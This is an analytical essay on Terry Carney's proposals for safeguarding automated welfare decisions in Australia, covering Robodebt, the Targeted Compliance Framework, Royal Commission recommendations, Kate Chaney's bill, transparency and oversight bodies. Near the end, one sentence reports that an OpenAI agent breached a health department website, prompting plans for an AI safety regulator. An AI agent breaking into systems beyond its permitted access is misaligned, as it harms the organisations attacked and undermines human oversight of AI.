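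Parliament had already passed a 2025 Act that retrospectively validated the practice for 2004 to 2020, exempted Robodebt's victims, and set up a scheme to pay affected people up to $600 each. Carney puts the overall cost at $286 million. He calls the payments arbitrary but treats the mistake as now irreversible, because recalculating each case would require daily work records that most people did not have. Centrelink had chosen not to use its powers to get those records from employers.

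The government could have waived all the overpayments without those records, but it said this would be unfair to other debtors. The Ombudsman thought this was a weak reason because the government had caused the overpayments, and Carney agrees. Waiver would also fit his argument about Robodebt that there is no debt unless Centrelink can establish one. It would not have helped people whom Centrelink had underpaid.

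### The Targeted Compliance Framework

The tribunal did not detect or refer the main legal fault in the TCF. In April 2022 Parliament made cancelling payments discretionary, so that officials would consider a person's circumstances first. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations did not reprogram its system, and automatic cancellations continued. The Ombudsman reported this in August 2025 and found that the department had taken ten months to pause the cancellations after recognising the problem. The Ombudsman's office was pressing the question of legality, which it had avoided under Robodebt.

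Deloitte could not give an assurance that any aspect of the system complied with the law. Carney reports that in one quarter 641,135 people were subject to the requirements and 194,670 of them (30.4 per cent) had a payment suspended. Only about 50 decisions a quarter led to a permanent loss of income support. But Economic Justice Australia, a welfare rights organisation, examined another fault. People had 28 days to reconnect with their employment agency, and the system started counting when they missed a requirement, although by law it should have started when they were first notified. Carney cites an estimate that this put about 310,000 people at risk of cancellation.

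Tribunals are also poorly suited to reviewing payment suspensions. Centrelink restores the payment, with back pay, once the person complies, usually long before an internal review and an appeal could finish. By then the tribunal can award little, even if the person missed the rent because of the suspension. The Ombudsman warned that a short suspension can be "catastrophic" for someone living below the poverty line.

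The Ombudsman's second report, in December 2025, found that officials often overturned the employment agencies' decisions. In 61 per cent of these cases, the reason was newly disclosed information. The agencies might have avoided many of these errors by asking people more questions at the start.

The Ombudsman can only recommend changes, and Carney says the department would not concede that it needed serious reform, though it did promise that public servants would again be involved in decisions about penalties. According to Carney, by August 2026 the department was planning to restart some of the paused parts of the system from 26 October. He thinks a full repair could take two years or more, because the government has long contracts with the private agencies that help run the system and cannot simply switch it off.

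## What safeguards does Carney propose, and would they work?

Carney's proposals start from two recommendations that the Robodebt Royal Commission made about automation. Recommendation 17.1 is that the Commonwealth should consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Where a department automates decisions, people should have a clear path to review, and the department's website should explain in plain language how the process works. The department should also make its business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. Recommendation 17.2 is that the Commonwealth should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, covering their technical workings, fairness, bias and ease of use.

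Carney wants the government to adopt both exactly as drafted, at least for welfare and other services that make large numbers of decisions about ordinary people. He accepts that areas such as commerce and customs may need more flexible rules.

### What the government has done

The Attorney-General's Department issued a consultation paper in November 2024, and its officials spoke with 46 organisations. Carney complains that the paper dealt with the form and content of a framework but neglected monitoring and enforcement. In February 2025 Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, published a transparency statement. The agency promised to test systems offline and to pause any that stopped meeting its standards, but it named only the types of work it might automate.

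A revised policy on AI in government followed in December 2025, requiring agencies to make someone accountable for each use of AI and to assess the risks. Carney doubts that anyone will enforce such rules well. He cites a February 2026 study by Kimberlee Weatherall and colleagues, who found that agencies complied inconsistently with their existing duty to publish AI transparency statements.

In July 2026 ministers promised a framework, led by the Attorney-General, for automated decisions in federal agencies. *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) reported it as one of the government's AI safety priorities. Carney saw too little detail to justify real optimism.

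Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would implement both recommendations, which Chaney says the government accepted but never carried out. Accepting them committed the government to little, since both were only that it "consider" acting.

Chaney's immediate concern was aged care. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), an algorithm determined the final funding for older people for most of a year, and staff could not override its mistakes. After complaints, an Ombudsman investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government agreed to a fix, but only for results that are "clearly incorrect".

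The parliamentary tracking site OPAX summarises the bill in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill would require agencies to assess risks before automating, tell people when a program has decided their case, explain the decision, and give staff the power to override high-risk systems. It would also generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgments, create a public register of systems, and let the Ombudsman audit them. The bill cannot pass without government votes. Of the five other Chaney bills on OPAX, four have dropped off parliament's list of pending business.

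In November 2026 the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). AI companies would also have to report hacks (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). A regulator for AI companies would not fill the role in Recommendation 17.2 unless it could also examine simple programs that departments run themselves, such as Robodebt.

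### Should every welfare algorithm be public?

Carney wants agencies to say on public websites where they use automation, and to give people the code on request. The Attorney-General's Department asked in its consultation paper how to balance openness about automation against protecting sensitive information about government systems, but Carney thinks this is the wrong question for welfare.

Carney's main example is the secret tool that assigns unemployed people to employment services. *The Automated Welfare State* cites a study of a similar Flemish tool, which was 2.6 times more likely to wrongly classify job seekers born abroad as at high risk of long-term unemployment. Outsiders couldn't check the Australian tool this way from its code alone, because measuring an error rate requires comparing predictions with what later happened to people. Publishing accuracy data might therefore help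 job seekers more than publishing the formula.

Carney would apply the same rule to private suppliers. He says that if no company will sell the government a system on these terms, the government should build its own, even if that costs more. If the government already uses a secret system, he thinks it should negotiate access within a reasonable time or replace the system. Services Australia's 2025 strategy lists full transparency as an advantage of building in-house and efficiency as an advantage of buying.

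One objection is that people would use published rules to cheat. This objection is weak for rules that set a payment or a debt, because those rules should follow the Act and so already be public. If Centrelink had published the averaging formula, nobody could have used it to get money they were not owed. The objection is stronger for software that selects people for fraud investigation, because a dishonest claimant who knew its thresholds could stay below them. Carney makes no exception for such software.

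Under Recommendation 17.1, algorithms should be available "to enable independent expert scrutiny". This wording leaves room for a compromise in which approved experts examine fraud software in confidence. Carney reads the recommendation as an unqualified right, which goes further than the wording requires.

Security is a good reason to withhold passwords, network details and personal records, but an expert can check a formula without most of these. Cost is a stronger objection. Replacing a commercial system could take years, and Carney does not estimate what his rule would cost or which services might suffer while the government paid for it. He replies that the expense is part of the cost of automating welfare, and that people who depend on benefits should not have to give up transparency so that the government can buy a cheaper system.

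### Notice that a person can use

Publishing code does little for someone who does not know that a computer decided their case. Carney therefore wants agencies to notify each affected person that the decision was automated, as European Union law requires for some automated decisions. The notice should come as soon as the person could act on it, and again at later stages, such as when Centrelink tells them about their right to go to the tribunal. It also has to make sense to people with very different levels of literacy and English.

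The privacy-law duty that starts on 10 December 2026 does not go this far. An agency can meet it with a general statement in its privacy policy, so a person whose payment falls must still suspect automation and look for the information themselves. The government is also consulting on wider privacy changes. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), these include a right to have personal information erased and a test of whether companies' use of information is fair and reasonable. Neither would require Centrelink to tell a person how it had calculated a debt.

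The 2026 disability insurance legislation comes closer, because it would require decision notices to state that a computer program made the decision. Carney calls the intention promising but says its value depends on what else the notice contains. If Centrelink had added that statement to its Robodebt letters, recipients would still not have known about the income averaging.

Centrelink uses computers so widely that a standard warning about their use could appear in almost every letter, and people might soon stop reading it. Carney acknowledges that researchers have not established what makes these notices useful. An agency could find out cheaply by giving claimants letters that contain a deliberate mistake but carry different notices, then counting how many people found the mistake with each notice.

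### A body that does not wait for complaints

In 2023 Carney suggested that the tribunal might hear a form of "administrative class action". By 2026 he was doubtful about using individual tribunal cases to challenge a program's design. He thought this might stretch merits review too far and attract vexatious claims. It would also correct little, since so few robodebts had reached the tribunal.

Carney prefers a separate oversight body, and considers the model Sheehy and Ng (2024) propose in *The Challenges of AI-Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law* the most effective so far. As he describes it, the body would review individual cases on application and high-profile matters automatically. It would also continuously monitor systems to ensure that agencies kept them updated and working as intended. This monitoring draws on legal scholar Aziz Huq's proposed right to a "well-calibrated"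 decision.

Checking that a system works as intended would not have stopped Robodebt, because it did what its designers wanted. Its fault was legal, as was the main fault in the Targeted Compliance Framework, but Recommendation 17.2 does not expressly include legality among the matters to audit. An effective auditor would have to compare the code with the Act and be able to stop a program while its lawfulness was in doubt. Carney calls for enforcement powers, which a body that can only recommend changes lacks.

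Sheehy and Ng also propose a default advocate for people who receive negative decisions. This would directly address the low rate of appeals, since people would no longer have to find help themselves. But even at one hour per case, Robodebt's peak of 20,000 debts a week would have required more than 500 full-time advocates. That expense might itself be useful, because an agency that had to pay for the advocates would have less reason to issue doubtful debts in bulk.

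A new body could also be as timid as the Ombudsman was over Robodebt. Chaney's bill would give the auditing role to the Ombudsman, whose reports on the compliance framework were much bolder. Legislation could protect a regulator's budget and require it to publish its doubts about legality, but its leaders would still have to be willing to confront the government.

### Harm or risk?

Many proposals for regulating automation would impose stricter duties on riskier systems. Carney argues that this approach has "no appeal at all" in welfare. His example is income apportionment. An official who looked at the small error in a single fortnight might have rated the practice low-risk, despite the total harm it caused.

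He also doubts that officials can judge which losses matter. A sum that seems trivial to them may cover a week's food for someone on benefits. He adds, citing W. G. Runciman's 1966 research on how people experience inequality, that an accusation of wrongdoing may hurt a poor person more than a financially secure one.

Carney follows the legal scholar Sylvia Lu in proposing to regulate the harms from automated systems. Lu would combine assessments of a system's likely harms with individual remedies and full disclosure. She identifies four main harms, to privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and says secrecy and a lack of accountability make them worse.

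For welfare, Carney prefers a list that Colin Watson and colleagues based on the experiences of Universal Credit users in Britain. It covers the resources people spend on using an online system, loss of control and independence, exposure to risks such as reputational damage, and harms specific to the service. Carney notes that it overlooks the speed and scale of automation. He applies the list's first category to the compliance framework because the department had invested too little in its computer systems. This is a poor fit because the category concerns the resources users spend.

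The difference between harm and risk is also smaller than Carney suggests. Before a program starts, its harms can only be predicted, so assessing them is a kind of risk assessment. A competent risk assessment of apportionment would have multiplied the small error by the number of people and fortnights. Noam Kolt, whose work Carney uses to criticise the government's consultation paper, proposes giving more weight to the worst possible outcomes when weighing the costs and benefits of regulation. That would improve risk assessment without abandoning it.

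Carney's argument does support the simpler rule that no welfare program should be exempt from the basic safeguards because an official has rated it low-risk. A regulator with limited staff would still have to decide which systems to inspect first, but it could base that choice on the number of people affected and the errors already found, while giving everyone notice and a right of review. Chaney's bill, by contrast, would reserve its human override for high-risk systems.

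### How Carney's view of prevention changed

In 2020 Carney wrote that Robodebt would surely have been less problematic if its designers had followed principles that the Administrative Review Council published in 2004. He describes a two-stage process for cases where tax and Centrelink records did not match. Centrelink would first invite the person to provide payslips or bank records. If the person did not or could not, Centrelink would have to obtain the fortnightly figures itself from employers or other institutions.

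This process would have met his legal objection, but it would also have removed much of the expected saving. Officers had not investigated most mismatches because checking them cost too much. The government expected up to $3.7 billion from pursuing them automatically, and the second stage would have brought back the cost of checking them. The principles were only guidance, so a department under pressure to save money could ignore them.

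By 2023 Carney wanted more than good design by officials. He said the people who will use a system should help create it, and called this "genuine co-design" a "non-negotiable first step". He thought Danish employment services showed that it could work, but he already considered it unlikely in Australian employment services, given their history of harsh policies imposed from above. He also had little faith in the alternatives. He wrote that impact statements like Canada's relied on cooperation from industry, and that companies could easily bend codes of ethics to suit their business.

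In 2026 Carney concluded that co-design "offers little". Ministers look for savings in confidence while they prepare the budget, and he says they will never publicise a measure in advance if they expect it to save as much as Robodebt was meant to. By the time welfare recipients hear of it, the government has already counted the savings. Consultation then tends to become a way to get approval for a decision already made. In his view, real co-design would let users decide whether a problem needed automation at all.

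Carney leaves open the possibility of the government announcing a measure as a trial and changing it in response to user feedback. The Department of Finance would have to accept that the savings might shrink, and a minister might have to admit that the original figure was wrong. He thinks this would be as hard politically as it was under Robodebt. He also thinks public hearings before an independent body, like those for a building development, would probably protect people adequately, but cost, delay and politics rule them out.

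The same politics could defeat Carney's own plan, since ministers who will not hold hearings may not want a regulator that can overrule them. The best answer is for Parliament to create the regulator before any particular saving is at stake, so that later ministers would have to change the law to avoid it. Co-design depends on ministers restraining themselves each time, even though the promised savings give them a reason not to. A permanent regulator is therefore more realistic, though the government had not created one three years after the Royal Commission.

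### What would have to change inside government?

Several scholars think that rules about automation miss the main cause of Robodebt. Monika Zalnieriute, a legal scholar, argues that others have embraced transparency, individual rights and fair procedure "without questioning their capacity to tackle power in the Automated State". Robodebt partly supports her argument, because the scheme continued until November 2019 even though, Carney says, every interested Australian knew by March 2018 that a crude form of automation was raising the debts. But legal procedure also helped to end the scheme, when Deanna Amato's case forced the government to concede. Zalnieriute also writes mainly about the power of technology companies, whereas in Robodebt the power belonged to the state.

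Jacob Priergaard's more specific explanation traces Robodebt to the budget process, the rules for checking that welfare recipients comply, and the division between the department that set welfare policy and the one that delivered payments. Ministers expected every department to find savings, but the delivery department could not change who qualified for a payment or how much they received. It could save money mainly by running its services more cheaply and pursuing more overpayments, and Robodebt offered a way to do both. Priergaard welcomes the new legal checks on policy proposals but says the Royal Commission's recommendations leave these pressures in place.

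His account explains why the scheme appealed to officials better than why they persisted after lawyers raised doubts. The public service's culture matters more in explaining their persistence. Andrew Podger, a former public service commissioner, told the Royal Commission that the service had become "overly responsive" to ministers. The social policy scholar Paul Henman builds on this in a 2025 article whose title calls officials "useful idiots" and denies that Robodebt was a failure of technology. Carney also blames a politicised service for the scheme's launch and stubborn defence, and thinks restoring honest advice would reduce the danger.

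Carney finds many of the same failings in the compliance framework, including poor coordination between policy and legal staff and weak checks for errors, which suggests that the problem was wider than loyalty to one government's policy. He now gives more weight to remedies outside the law. In his December 2025 lecture, he concluded that law reform had served individual grievances well but had not dealt adequately with systemic harm, for which other governance measures might work better.

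The American legal scholar Cary Coglianese is more hopeful about automation. In a passage Carney quoted in 2023, Coglianese argues that an automated state must also be "an empathic state", where people can still speak to a human and have their difficulties acknowledged. Chaney similarly argues that computers can handle routine decisions quickly and consistently, leaving public servants more time for complex ones. This works only if the government spends some of the savings on those public servants, whereas Robodebt's budget depended on using fewer of them.
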